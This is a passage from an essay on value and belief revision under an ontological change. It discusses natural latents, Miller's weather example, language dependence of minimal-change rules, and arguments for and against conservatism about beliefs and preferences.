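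- Redundancy: an agent can work out the latent from either observable alone.

A natural latent meets both conditions. One example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, where the observables are two well-separated portions of the gas. Either portion is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion don't help predict the other.

Suppose both agents' latents satisfy Mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first agent can be sure her latent is a function of the other's, whatever the other agent uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. In the gas example, the temperature is information that both portions share, and the other agent's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must determine the temperature. The condition is also necessary because the other agent could use the state of either portion as its latent, so the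 first agent can be sure only if each portion determines her latent on its own.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Unless the coin is nearly fair, both batches will almost always have the same majority, heads or tails. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, and the theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

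This is encouraging for the temperature agent. The function maps the new model's latent to the old one, in the same direction as de Blanc's φ, so the agent can apply its old utility function to the result. But the guarantee covers only predictions on which the two models agree. Near absolute zero, where temperature and average kinetic energy are no longer proportional, the classical model makes false predictions, and the theorem does not determine which of the two quantities the agent should keep steady. Some of the things an agent values may also correspond to no natural latent. For example, the owner's birthplace leaves no trace in anything the agent can observe, so it fails Redundancy.

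Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, also from 2025, extends the idea to whole systems of concepts. The post *Condensation* explains it with an imagined information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. To limit the amount of text, the desk should put whatever several answers share in its own notebook, such as one on differential equations for questions about both fluids and populations. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly efficient ways of organising the same information have approximately matching latents, so people who use them can translate between their concepts.

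A 2026 follow-up, *Research directions in condensation*, is more cautious about how closely the two systems' concepts match. If both systems satisfy a strict efficiency condition and their concepts are different enough in scope, the concepts should pair off one to one. Without that difference in scope, each concept in one system depends on a small group of concepts in the other. The paper describes its main example, built from rolls of biased dice, as rather artificial, and it is unclear how many realistic cases the theorems cover.

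*Condensation and relevance* notes that natural latents and condensation both assume the agents already agree about a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. De Blanc's fixed sensors and actions play the same role. An agent that also changed what it could observe would lose the common ground all three methods depend on.

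## Does the smallest change depend on how the old values were written down?

An agent can describe the same possible states in different ways. Any rule that measures a change by counting features or comparisons can give different answers under different descriptions. The philosopher David Miller showed this in 1974 with an example about the weather.

### Miller's weather

Suppose a gardener wants tomorrow to be hot, rainy and windy, and then learns that it can't be hot. If she looks for the weather that differs from her target in the fewest features, she should hope for a day that is rainy and windy but not hot, since that changes only one feature.

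Her neighbour calls a day Minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and Arizonan if it is both hot and windy or neither. He also has the word "hot", so he can describe every kind of weather that she can. In his terms she wanted a hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan day, and the nearest substitute is a day that is still Minnesotan and Arizonan but not hot. Such a day is also neither rainy nor windy, so by her count it is as far from her target as possible.

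They could also mix their vocabularies. The table shows how many features change for each kind of weather that is still possible.

| Weather without heat | Hot, rainy, windy | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | Hot, rainy, Arizonan | Hot, Minnesotan, windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy and windy | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Rainy and still | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Dry and windy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Dry and still | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

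Each of the four substitutes is the nearest in one of the vocabularies. Logic does not determine whether "rainy" or "Minnesotan" is the basic word. The neighbour defined "Minnesotan" from "hot" and "rainy", but that does not make it artificial, because someone who grew up with his words could define "rainy" in the same way, as both hot and Minnesotan, or neither.

Miller was writing about verisimilitude, the closeness of a false theory to the truth. Raclavský explains in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude* that Miller was attacking a proposal by Pavel Tichý, who measured a theory's distance from the truth by the share of its claims that are wrong. If the day is in fact hot, rainy and windy, a forecast of "not hot, rainy, windy" is wrong on one claim in three, and a forecast of "not hot, dry, still" is wrong on all three. In the neighbour's vocabulary, the scores are reversed.

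In 1988 Dalal proposed a rule for belief revision that is a close counterpart to Tichý's measure. The agent moves to the worlds that fit the new information and differ from her old worlds in the truth values of the fewest sentence letters, a number logicians call the Hamming distance. If the gardener had believed that tomorrow would be hot, rainy and windy, Dalal's rule would give her the same conflicting forecasts. Yet the rule satisfies all the AGM postulates for revision, as *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) notes, so those postulates do not rule out language dependence. The extensionality postulate guarantees only syntax independence, the equal treatment of equivalent sentences in one language. Language independence is a stronger condition, which requires the result to stay the same when the agent redescribes the whole problem with different letters.

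A vocabulary that seems less natural can sometimes give the better revision. In *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders*, Haldimann and Beierle (2022) describe two programs running on a computer. Usually both or neither can reach the internet, but sometimes an odd firewall setting lets only one through. An engineer could use one letter for each program's access, or one letter for the first program's access and another for whether exactly one program has access. Suppose she believes that both programs have access, and then learns that the first does not. With the first pair of letters, Dalal's rule makes her conclude that the second program is still online. With the second pair, it makes her conclude that the firewall is normal and so neither program is online. The second conclusion is the better guess because the programs usually have the same access, even though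 the second pair of letters seems more artificial.

### Splitting an option in two

Counting comparisons between options has a similar weakness. The following example does not come from the literature, but readers can check it by counting.

Suppose an agent ranks A, B, C and comes to prefer C to A, as the diner did with her restaurants. The rankings C, A, B and B, C, A tie because each reverses two comparisons. Now suppose A is a restaurant with two dining rooms, which the agent likes equally but lists as separate options. Her new preference puts C above both rooms. Moving C to the top reverses three comparisons, one with each room and one with B. Moving both rooms to the bottom reverses four, two with C and two with B, so moving C is now the smaller change. If she split C into two options instead, moving A to the bottom would be the smaller change.

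| Options on the list | Reversed by C, A, B | Reversed by B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 2 |
| A₁, A₂, B, C | 3 | 4 |
| A, B, C₁, C₂ | 4 | 3 |
| A, B₁, B₂, C | 3 | 3 |

In general, if A, B and C have a, b and c equally good variants, both revisions reverse the ac comparisons between A and C. The ranking C, A, B also reverses the bc comparisons between B and C, while B, C, A also reverses the ab comparisons between A and B. So C, A, B is the smaller change whenever c is less than a. Whichever of A and C has more variants keeps its place relative to B, even though the agent's tastes are the same on every list. Counting the options whose desirability changes gives the same result, because the agent has to revalue two items to move an option that has been split in two.

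She can restore the tie by weighting the variants. The two rooms split A's weight of 1 equally, and each reversed comparison counts as the product of the two options' weights. Moving C to the top then counts as ½ + ½ + 1 = 2, and moving the rooms to the bottom counts as 4 × ½ = 2. But she has to know that the rooms should share one unit. If she had started from the list of four and given every item a weight of 1, the smaller change would again be the one to C, A, B. Her ranking does not contain these weights. She could base them on the probability that each option will be available, or on how often she expects to choose between them, but then the size of the change would depend on those estimates as well as on her values.

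An agent that replaces its ontology is especially likely to face this problem, because the new model may describe some things in much finer detail than others. Suppose the new model distinguishes a thousand states within what the agent used to call A and only ten within C. If the agent counts every comparison equally, A stays ranked above B, even if the agent cares about none of the new distinctions.

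### What counts as one preference?

Even with a fixed list of options, the count depends on which relation the agent takes as basic. Alechina and colleagues use "better than", "equally good" and "incomparable", but they also try a language with only "at most as good as" and negation. In that language, Alice's preference for apples over bananas becomes two sentences: bananas are at most as good as apples, and it is not the case that apples are at most as good as bananas.

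As before, giving up the first of these sentences requires dropping one more sentence than there are options in between. Giving up the second always requires dropping just one, because the language has no rule for deriving a negated sentence. When "better than" was basic, Alice had to drop three preferences to stop strictly preferring apples to bananas. Now she can drop one sentence. She still holds that bananas are at most as good as apples, and she keeps all her views on pears and oranges.

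The number of removals is low because the rules have a gap. Alice still thinks that apples are better than pears and that bananas are at most as good as pears, from which most people would infer that apples are better than bananas. Alechina and colleagues accept that rules for such inferences make sense, but leave them out because a fast algorithm does not seem possible with them. If Alice used those rules, each of the two fruits in between would give her two separate ways to derive the sentence she wants to drop. She would have to remove a premise from each derivation, so she would need at least five removals. Giving up the same preference therefore takes three removals, one, or at least five, depending on the language and its rules.

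### How much survives if no description is special?

One response is to accept only methods whose results never depend on the description, a condition that Haldimann and Beierle make precise. A vocabulary of n letters has 2ⁿ worlds, and any one-to-one matching of its worlds with those of another vocabulary counts as a redescription. A revision method is language independent if redescribing and then revising always gives the same result as revising and then redescribing.

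Dalal's rule passes this test for some redescriptions. Renaming the letters doesn't affect how many of them change, and neither does replacing "rainy" with "dry". Three letters give eight worlds, which can be rearranged in 40,320 ways. Only 48 of these rearrangements preserve every Hamming distance (6 ways to reorder the letters times 8 ways to choose which to negate), and Miller's redescription is not one of them.

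Marquis and Schwind, in *Lost in Translation*, compare methods of revising and merging beliefs by how robust they are to translations of the letters. They find that a method can meet the usual standards of rationality and still lack the most basic nontrivial form of language independence. Methods based on the Hamming distance have this form but are less robust than methods based on the drastic distance, which treats any two different worlds as equally far apart.

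The drawback of this robustness is that if all worlds are equally far away, an agent whose beliefs conflict with new information revises like the forgetful agent and keeps only that information. In a finite language, no method that ignores every redescription preserves more than this.

To prove it, let [K] be the set of worlds where all the agent's beliefs are true, and [p] the set where the new sentence p is true. The method takes these two sets and returns a third, [K ∗ p]. By AGM's Success postulate, the result lies inside [p], and by Consistency, it is nonempty whenever [p] is. Suppose the method is also neutral, meaning that rearranging the worlds in both inputs rearranges the result in the same way.

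1. Suppose p contradicts K, so that no world belongs to both [K] and [p].
2. Choose any two worlds in [p] and swap them, leaving every other world in place.
3. Neither world is in [K], so [K] stays the same. Both are in [p], so [p] stays the same too.
4. The inputs are unchanged, so the result must be unchanged. By neutrality, it must therefore contain both of the swapped worlds or neither.
5. This is true of every pair, so the result contains either all of [p] or nothing. Consistency excludes the second possibility.

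The agent therefore believes only p and what follows from it. Haldimann and Beierle had already shown that this operation, which they call trivial update, is language independent and that Dalal's rule is not. The argument also implies that no other neutral method on belief sets can satisfy Success and Consistency when the input conflicts with the old beliefs. Full neutrality makes all four kinds of weather without heat equally good substitutes for the gardener's target, so she keeps no part of her wish for rain or wind.

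The agent can keep more if the method acts on a ranking of worlds by plausibility and not just on a belief set. Haldimann and Beierle show that several well-known methods are language independent when they act on such a ranking. The proof then fails at the third step, because swapping two worlds with different ranks changes the ranking. These methods preserve more only because the agent has already ranked some worlds above others.

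De Blanc's requirement that labels be irrelevant is milder for the same reason. His method also uses the models' transitions and sensor readings, which usually change when two states are swapped. If the temperature agent had only its old utility function and a bare list of quantum states, it would be worse off than the gardener. Swapping two quantum states would leave this information unchanged, so a neutral method would have to give every quantum state the same utility.

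Haldimann and Beierle also try a less drastic approach, based on Parikh's idea that a revision should keep any belief that shares no letters with the new information. Since a redescription can reveal divisions that the original letters hide, they propose to protect whatever is separate from the input under at least one description. The corner shop example shows that this protects too much. With one letter for "the shop is open" and another for "the lights are on", Parikh's condition means that the woman must still believe the shop is open when she sees that its lights are off. If she replaces the first letter with one for "the shop is open if and only if the lights are on", she must keep that belief instead. She can't keep both, because together they imply that the lights are on.

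### Natural properties

A more traditional reply is that the vocabularies are not equally good. The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are natural, meaning roughly that they mark real similarities between things and appear in the laws of nature. If being rainy is more natural than being Minnesotan, the gardener should count changes in her own vocabulary.

In *Not Enough There There*, Titelbaum (2010) doubts that this would help with a parallel problem about evidence. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone observes them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, yet we expect the next one to be green. Titelbaum proves that no relation of evidential support can treat all predicates alike and also favour one hypothesis over another when neither is logically connected to the evidence.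 So some properties must get special treatment before any evidence arrives. His proof resembles the one about worlds, since it constructs a language in which swapping predicates exchanges the two hypotheses and leaves the evidence unchanged.

Titelbaum grants that natural properties may exist, but asks how anyone could identify them. If the list of natural properties is an empirical matter, we have to infer it from evidence, but we need the list to know what the evidence supports. Lewis also thought that words tend to refer to natural properties where they can, which might suggest trusting established words over new ones. Titelbaum answers with the example of a late eighteenth-century chemist who wonders whether "phlogiston", the older word, or "oxygen" picks out something real.

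Someone might start with a rough list of words and some opinions about evidence, and adjust each to fit the other until they agree. Titelbaum asks whether everyone who did this would reach the same list. If they would not, the result depends on where each person started. If they would, the procedure must favour "green" over "grue", even for a person who began with "grue" on the list. We also cannot exclude words just because their definitions are complicated. Biologists are happy to use "bilaterally symmetrical", which is complicated if we define it by which fins an animal has on its left and right.

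Even with a correct list of natural properties, we would still have to show that people's values should follow that list. The properties in the laws of physics are good candidates for being natural, but few people care about them for their own sake. Many people value being at home, which is hardly a natural property in Lewis's sense.

However, Titelbaum's conclusion is easier to accept for values than for evidence. He suggests that what a body of evidence supports depends partly on features of the person who has it, which is unwelcome to anyone who wants objective standards of evidence. But preferences belong to somebody, so it is reasonable for the features that matter in revising them to vary from person to person. We then need to know which features matter to each person, and we can't learn that from a list of natural properties.

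### Metres and yards

Raclavský thinks that dependence on concepts is harmless. He imagines two people standing side by side, one measuring the distance to an object in metres and the other in yards. To compare their estimates, we first convert them to the same unit. It would be absurd to demand that correct estimates in different units contain the same number. He thinks Miller makes a similar demand by asking for distances between theories that stay the same in every vocabulary. For Raclavský, no set of concepts is privileged, so closeness to the truth is always relative to a particular set.

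The analogy is weaker than it looks because changing from metres to yards multiplies every distance by the same factor, so it never alters which of two objects is nearer. But the gardener's and her neighbour's vocabularies put the four substitutes in opposite orders. Raclavský can answer that both should convert their descriptions to one set of basic concepts and count the differences using those. If they choose the gardener's, "not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan" becomes "not hot, rainy, windy", and everyone agrees that it differs from the target in one feature. This settles the matter once they have agreed on the basic concepts, but they disagree about what to hope for because their basic concepts differ.

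Tichý's own defence went further. He denied that anyone can translate between the two languages, because their possible worlds consist of different basic facts. His evidence was that the opposite of a hot, rainy, windy day is dry, still and not hot in one language, but rainy, windy and not hot in the other. Raclavský admits that Tichý's denial is hard to believe, since the same water falls from the sky under either description. He prefers to say that the sentences describe the same weather but have different meanings, because they combine different concepts.

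Paris and Vencovska (2017), in *Translation Invariance and Miller's Weather Example*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from Miller. They work out which rearrangements of the basic possibilities a translation can produce, and suggest that rational principles for assigning probabilities should still hold after translation. But a principle can meet this requirement without determining a unique answer. Raclavský's position may be adequate for scientists comparing theories, who can agree on a vocabulary first. An agent in an ontological crisis has replaced one set of concepts with another and has to act on a single ranking. If neither set is privileged, the agent needs some other reason to measure change in the old concepts or the new ones.

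### What the wording can record

In some cases, the choice of words carries information about the agent. Suppose the gardener enjoys heat, rain and wind, each for its own sake. If it can't be hot, she would still like the other two. Her sister also wants a hot, rainy, windy day, but because she grows plants that need water and moving air when it's hot. Those plants rot in cool rain and break in cool wind, so if it can't be hot, she wants it to be dry and still. The gardener's values fit the ordinary vocabulary, while her sister's fit Miller's, because "hot if and only if rainy" describes what her plants need.

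The sisters look identical if we know only what each wants most. Their rankings of all eight kinds of weather would be enough to tell them apart, and neither would then need a rule about similarity. But when the ontology changes, even complete rankings can fail to distinguish two people, because a ranking covers only the old states.

Belief bases, which list only the sentences an agent holds independently and not those derived from them, record some of this information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Abe and Bob. Both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry (p), and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it (q). Abe's basic beliefs are p and q. Bob's are p and p ↔ q, because he expects Ms Smith to vote with her party. Each base implies everything in the other, so Abe and Bob have the same belief set.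 Then both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe drops p and still believes that Ms Smith will vote for it. Bob also drops p, but he keeps p ↔ q and concludes that she will vote against it.

A method that used only their belief set would have to revise Abe's and Bob's beliefs in the same way. According to the encyclopedia, AGM theorists handle the case by giving Abe a selection function that favours q and Bob one that favours p ↔ q. This works equally well, but it stores the difference outside the belief set. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) takes an intermediate approach. It weakens the postulate of syntax independence so that two bases with the same consequences may have different orderings of worlds.

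A base can also record accidental choices of wording, which then affect the revision. Suppose one person writes "I want rain" and "I want wind" as separate entries, and another writes "I want rain and wind" as a single entry. When rain becomes impossible, the first person drops one entry and keeps the wish for wind. The second has to drop her only entry, so she loses the wish for wind too. She may have wanted both or nothing, or she may have combined two separate wishes for brevity. A rule that follows the wording treats these cases the same way, so its results depend on how carefully the base was written.

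Aguilera-Ventura, Ben-Naim and Herzig (2025), in *Minimal Change in Modal Logic S5*, argue that two bases that ought to change differently should not count as equivalent. They object that syntax-sensitive methods use the difference between Abe and Bob without explaining it. They blame the weak conditional of classical logic, because p ↔ q covers only what is actually the case, while Bob's belief also covers what Ms Smith would do if the party took the other side.

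They therefore use a modal logic, which can express what is possible or necessary. In this logic, "p strictly implies q" means that q is true in every possible situation where p is true. An agent's beliefs describe a set of possible situations, one of which is actual. When she revises, she first changes the set as little as she can, and then changes the truth values of as few letters as she can in the actual situation.

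Suppose Bob believes that the party supports the subsidy, and that its support strictly implies Ms Smith's vote. He then learns that she will vote against it. His set of situations includes none where the party supports the subsidy and she opposes it, so he can keep the set only by moving to a situation where both oppose it. Abe has no such rule, so he can move to a situation where only her vote has changed and go on believing that the party supports the subsidy. The two men's beliefs are no longer equivalent, so this is consistent with equivalent sentences having the same effect. The gardener's sister could similarly write down that she wants rain on hot days and only on hot days, whatever tomorrow is like.

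This solution makes the method independent of syntax but not of language. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues give an example, which we can again put in terms of weather. Suppose someone believes that rain is impossible and then learns that it is necessary. If "rain" is the only letter in her language, she just accepts this. If the language also has a letter for wind, the same method makes her conclude that wind is either necessary or impossible, even though she had no view about wind and has learned nothing about it. This happens because the method adds up distances over all the possible situations, so it favours sets with only one situation, and in any single situation there either is wind or there isn't.

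## Why should an agent favour its old values at all?

A rule that keeps changes small is worth having only if an agent has some reason to keep her old values. Grüne-Yanoff tries to supply this reason with a principle of preference conservatism. If someone prefers A to B, and this is consistent with her other preferences, she is justified in keeping the preference until it is defeated. It is defeated if she has better reasons to drop it than to keep it, or if the reasons on both sides are equally good and she can drop it without contradicting her other preferences.

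Suppose the diner has equally good reasons for and against each of her three preferences. The principle doesn't protect her preference for the Afghan restaurant over the Bangladeshi one, because she can drop it and consistently keep the other two. For the same reason, it doesn't protect her preference for the Bangladeshi restaurant over the Chinese one. But it does protect her preference for Afghan over Chinese, because that follows from the other two. Tastes that rest on no reasons raise another difficulty. If having no reasons on either side counts as a tie, the principle protects hardly any of these tastes, so Grüne-Yanoff presumably has in mind cases where there are reasons to compare.

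The principle permits an agent to keep a preference it already has. But the temperature agent has to adopt a new preference, framed in quantum terms, so it needs a reason to choose one that resembles the old one. Grüne-Yanoff gives three arguments for conservatism, which we can test on this case.

### Cost, stored reasoning and stability

The first argument is that revision takes effort, both to work out what has to change and to live by the new values. After a change of ontology, the first kind of effort counts against the old values. De Blanc's agent has to search for a map between two models to keep its old goal, and it could adopt a simple new one with much less effort. The effort of living by new values favours the old ones, but only in creatures whose feelings persist after their beliefs change. A man who stops believing that God forbids work on Sundays may feel guilty every Sunday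 for years. A machine has no such difficulty if its designers can overwrite its utility function.

Grüne-Yanoff also describes preferences as capital that stores past reasoning. Someone who has forgotten why she adopted a preference can still benefit from that reasoning by keeping the preference. Suppose the physician who ranked his treatments by the four humours can't remember where one of his preferences came from. He thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he learned it by watching patients, in which case it is right nine times in ten. Otherwise he deduced it from the humours, and it is right half the time. Its overall chance of being right is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, so he should keep it until he can check. But if the theory of humours was worse than guesswork, and right only three times in ten, the chance falls to 0.48 and he would do slightly better to reverse the preference.

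So an agent's stored reasoning can still be useful after she gives up the theory she held at the time, but how useful it is depends on how often she relied on that theory. The calculation also assumes that a preference can be right or wrong. This makes sense for preferences about treatments, which either help patients or don't, but it's not obvious that it does for someone who values kindness for its own sake.

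The remaining argument is that people need stable preferences, both to plan and to remain who they are. Suppose the temperature agent could build a heating system that costs 4 now and brings benefits worth 10 over the coming decades, but only if the agent keeps maintaining it. If the agent is certain to keep its goal, it gains 6 by building. If it thinks it has only a 30 per cent chance of keeping its goal through the next revolution in physics, its expected gain is 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, and it should not build. An agent that makes long plans therefore benefits from a settled policy of carrying its values over.

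After the revolution, however, an agent can plan as long as its new values are stable. An agent that had switched to wanting the region cold could plan for decades around that goal. Planning gives it a reason to favour its old values only if it already has plans under way, since a half-built heating system is of little use to an agent that wants cold.

The point about identity applies better to people. If a believer loses her faith but goes on visiting the sick, her friends still recognise her as the same person. Grüne-Yanoff adds, though, that we should avoid unsettling someone's identity only to the extent that identity is a value in itself. An addict who wants to lose his craving may be glad to become a somewhat different person.

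### Is holding a belief a reason to keep it?

Philosophers have mostly discussed conservatism about beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*, the standard version holds that merely having a belief gives it some justification. In 1986, Gilbert Harman defended a more modest version, on which a person may keep a belief unless she has a special reason to give it up. He pointed out that people forget their evidence. Many people believe that India has a larger population than the United States but can't remember how they learned it, and it would be unreasonable to ask them to give up the belief for that reason.

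Kevin McCain proposed a version in 2008 with two exceptions. A believer loses her justification for p if she has better reasons to believe that p is false. She also loses it if the reasons on each side are equally good and the denial of p fits her other beliefs at least as well as p does. The second exception resembles Grüne-Yanoff's rule about ties, but Grüne-Yanoff considers only whether dropping the preference would be consistent. Hamid Vahid, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, objects that in McCain's version all the justification comes from the evidence and the fit between beliefs, so the mere fact of believing contributes nothing.

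David Christensen has argued against conservatism since the 1990s. Suppose someone tosses a coin, can't see how it landed, and decides to believe it landed tails. She would be unreasonable to keep this belief, though she has no special reason to think it false. Christensen concludes that when someone has a belief about India but has forgotten where she learned it, background knowledge supports her belief, such as the likelihood that her source was reliable and that somebody would have corrected a mistake. Vahid replies that neither example involves lost evidence. The coin-tosser never had any, and the other person has forgotten only which source she relied on.

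Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, imagines a belief-downloader to separate the fact of holding a belief from the evidence for it. The device scans the brains of its user and another person, finds a proposition about fish on which they disagree, and replaces the user's belief with the other person's. The user might start out believing that there are 17 species of trout and end up believing that there are 18. She doesn't know in advance which belief will change, so she has no particular reason to distrust any of them. She should use the device if the other person knows more about fish, but not if the other person knows less. If they are equally well informed, Christensen thinks it makes no difference whether she uses it. On this view, already holding a belief gives her no reason to keep it, because the aim is to have true beliefs, regardless of who held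 them first.

Suppose a device let a violinist swap preferences with a stranger who is just as thoughtful but cares about gardening instead of music. Few people in her position would be indifferent to the swap. Two equally reliable beliefs about trout are equally likely to be true, but there may be no fact that makes a love of music or of gardening correct. Christensen notes that practical rationality does not have to be impartial in the way he requires of beliefs. His argument still applies to the physician's preferences among treatments, because the physician wants whatever heals his patients. If there are moral truths, it applies to moral values too.

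The violinist has a good reason to refuse the swap, because she judges it by what she cares about now, and a life of gardening would contain less music. But an agent in an ontological crisis can't reason this way, since its old preferences don't rank the new options. It would first need a translation of its old values, and it is still deciding whether to adopt one.

Some other objections to conservatism about beliefs have less force against conservatism about values. One is that two people with very different but equally coherent beliefs would both be justified, although they can't both be right. That is awkward for a theory of belief, but it's no reason to object when one person loves opera and another loves football. Another objection is that someone with equal evidence for two rival hypotheses could make one of them justified simply by believing it. But a diner who likes two restaurants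 equally can harmlessly pick one and become a regular.

The philosopher Roger White raised a worry about beliefs that does apply to values. If someone believes p, she will think that changing her mind would lead her into error, so she seems to have a reason to avoid any challenge to p. Similarly, an agent devoted to its present values could have a reason to avoid learning physics that might unsettle them.

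Abelard Podgorski suggested in 2016 that the relevant rules govern when to reopen a question. On his view, nobody has to reconsider a belief until she has a positive reason to, even if she no longer has evidence for it. This is sensible advice about values too, as people would get little done if they constantly had to defend their tastes. But an ontological crisis is clearly a reason to reopen the question, so the advice doesn't protect the old values when an agent replaces its ontology.

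Recent writers still defend conservatism about beliefs. Holtrop (2025), in *Epistemic Conservatism beyond mere belief*, argues that it fits deep-seated intuitions about what it is to hold a belief. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that agents should keep beliefs that their earlier evidence supported, even if their later evidence no longer does. Otherwise their beliefs would foreseeably become less accurate, and they would accept sets of bets that guarantee a loss. The accuracy argument applies only where there is a truth to be accurate about, but the betting argument has a counterpart for preferences. Someone whose preferences keep switching back and forth can lose money on swaps, as the stamp collector did with her cycle. This is a reason to avoid such switching, but if an agent changes its values only once, because its old ones no longer apply,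 the argument gives it no reason to prefer one replacement to another.

### Keeping what one values

G. A. Cohen defended a different kind of conservatism in his 2011 essay *Rescuing Conservatism*. He thought we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with somewhat better ones. A curator who shares this view might refuse to destroy a painting worth 10 to obtain one worth 11, but agree if the new one were worth 30. Someone who only wanted to maximise value would accept both exchanges.

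Cohen's view concerns the things people value, not their attitudes towards them. A dealer who keeps trading up to better paintings may replace every one she owns without her taste ever changing. The curator could keep all his paintings but come to love them for quite different reasons. A rule of minimal change to preferences would protect the dealer's taste, but it would protect the curator's paintings only if his preferences already favoured them.

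Attachment to particular things can make a change of ontology easier to handle. Suppose a woman treasures her grandmother's jade pendant and then learns that jade is two different minerals. She has to decide how she feels about jadeite and nephrite if she valued the pendant as an example of jade, but if she valued that particular pendant, she can go on treasuring it without knowing which mineral it contains. She still has to be able to identify the pendant in her new world model. Someone whose deepest attachment was to God can't do the equivalent after concluding that God doesn't exist.

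Cohen's reasoning for preserving valuable things might also support keeping some attitudes, such as those that partly make up a lifelong friendship. But it covers only what has value, so it would not support keeping a craving or a grudge. An agent would have to judge which of its attitudes are good before it could apply this kind of conservatism.

### The reversal test

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord published a test for status quo bias in 2006. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as average intelligence. The test is to ask her whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If she says yes, she needs to explain why the present level is better than both higher and lower ones. Without an explanation, we have reason to suspect that she favours it merely because it is the present level.

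She might explain that evolution has already adjusted the quantity, that any change would have transition costs, or that its effects would be risky. Bostrom and Ord discuss all three explanations and answer the last two with a second test. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and we prevent this with a treatment that permanently raises it by the same amount. Later, the chemical disappears. If we would not then want to undo the treatment, that suggests the increase would have been good in the first place.

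Both tests are less revealing when the quantity is part of someone's values. Suppose a woman gives a benefit to strangers half the weight of the same benefit to her family. She would choose 10 for strangers over 4 for her family, because half of 10 is 5. If the weight fell to 0.3, she would choose her family, which is worse by 1 according to her present values. She would also choose 6 for her family over 10 for strangers. If the weight rose to 0.7, she would choose the strangers, which is again worse by 1 according to her present values. She therefore opposes a change in either direction, and she can explain why without appealing to the status quo. For the same reason, if a treatment had offset some threat to her values, she would want to undo it once the threat had gone.

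Her explanation shows only that keeping her values is best as judged by those values, which would be true of almost any values. It does little to help someone who asks whether 0.5 was a good weight to begin with. The shopper deciding how to value jadeite can't use this explanation either, because she has no existing value for jadeite to keep. If she thinks 10 is better than both 8 and 12, she needs another reason, such as that the difference between the minerals doesn't matter to her.

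### Following reasons instead

An alternative to conservatism is to drop an attitude when it loses its support. *Reason maintenance and belief revision* compares two theories of belief. On the coherence theory, an agent may keep any belief that fits with her others, wherever it came from. On the foundations theory, she may keep a derived belief only while a non-circular argument from her basic beliefs still supports it. Jon Doyle's program for recording reasons follows the foundations theory. Each stored reason lists some items that must be present, some that must be absent, and a conclusion.

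A coherence theorist would let the physician keep his ranking of treatments after he stops believing in the humours, because the ranking contradicts nothing he now believes. A foundations theorist would let him keep it only if he had another reason for it, such as having seen patients recover.

Doyle shows that the theories are more similar than they look, because people use "conservatism" in two senses. It can mean that a belief persists until something counts against it, or that a revision changes no more than necessary. His program is conservative in the second sense, since it is designed to stay as close as possible to its old state when a reason changes. It can also behave conservatively in the first sense if someone adds a reason to keep each belief unless something has directly challenged it. Anyone applying such a rule to values would have to decide whether a change of ontology counts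 as a direct challenge.

Gärdenfors objects that keeping track of reasons takes too much computation, and that an entrenchment ordering already contains the useful information. On this view, one belief can be treated as a reason for another if giving up the first makes the agent give up the second. Doyle replies that this fails when a belief has two independent supports. The agent can give up either support and still keep the belief, so neither would count as a reason. As for computation, if reasons never depend on something being absent, doubling the number of beliefs makes an update take at most about eight times as long. The time to revise with a fixed entrenchment ordering can grow exponentially.

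Recorded reasons can settle some questions that minimal change leaves open. For example, the temperature agent has to choose whether to hold the temperature or the average kinetic energy steady. If its designers recorded that they wanted to keep seedlings alive, the agent can ask which of the two would do that. But it then has to identify seedlings in the quantum model. And if it wanted a steady temperature for its own sake, there is no further reason behind that value to help it choose.

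An agent that drops values when it loses the reasons for them can also drop too much. Someone may have learned to be kind because she thought God commanded it, and have long since come to care about other people for their own sake. If she lost her faith and revised her values using a record of how her kindness began, she would have to stop caring. A foundations theorist can answer that her kindness has become a basic value. But then she has to update the record whenever she comes to value something in a new way, and people often don't notice when that happens.

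### How people revise their beliefs

Psychologists have tested whether people make minimal changes when new information contradicts their beliefs. Elio and Pelletier (1997), in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, gave 120 students short problems with several possible revisions to choose from. In one, students were told that any ruin with a force field has aliens called Pylons living in it, and that the tallest ruin has no Pylons. It followed that the tallest ruin had no force field, but the students then learned that it did. On science-fiction problems of this form, 83 per cent of students gave up the general rule, and 17 per cent decided that there were Pylons after all. Gärdenfors had suggested the opposite, that laws should normally outlast isolated facts.

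Another experiment, with 35 students, tested whether people keep a conclusion that has lost its support. An initial fact implied one conclusion, which implied another. The students then learned that the first conclusion was false. They could have kept the second conclusion and still restored consistency, but 81 per cent of their answers marked it as uncertain. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people may care more about whether one belief depends on another than about how many beliefs they change, which is close to what a foundations theorist would recommend.

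Two further experiments compared people's choices with four formal definitions of minimal change. In one problem, restated here with four lamps, you know at first that the lamps are either all on or all off, and then learn that the first is on and the last two are off. Dalal's rule implies that the second lamp is off, because the new state then differs from "all off" in only one lamp. The other three definitions leave the second lamp undecided. Offered these two answers, 94 per cent of the 120 students left it undecided.

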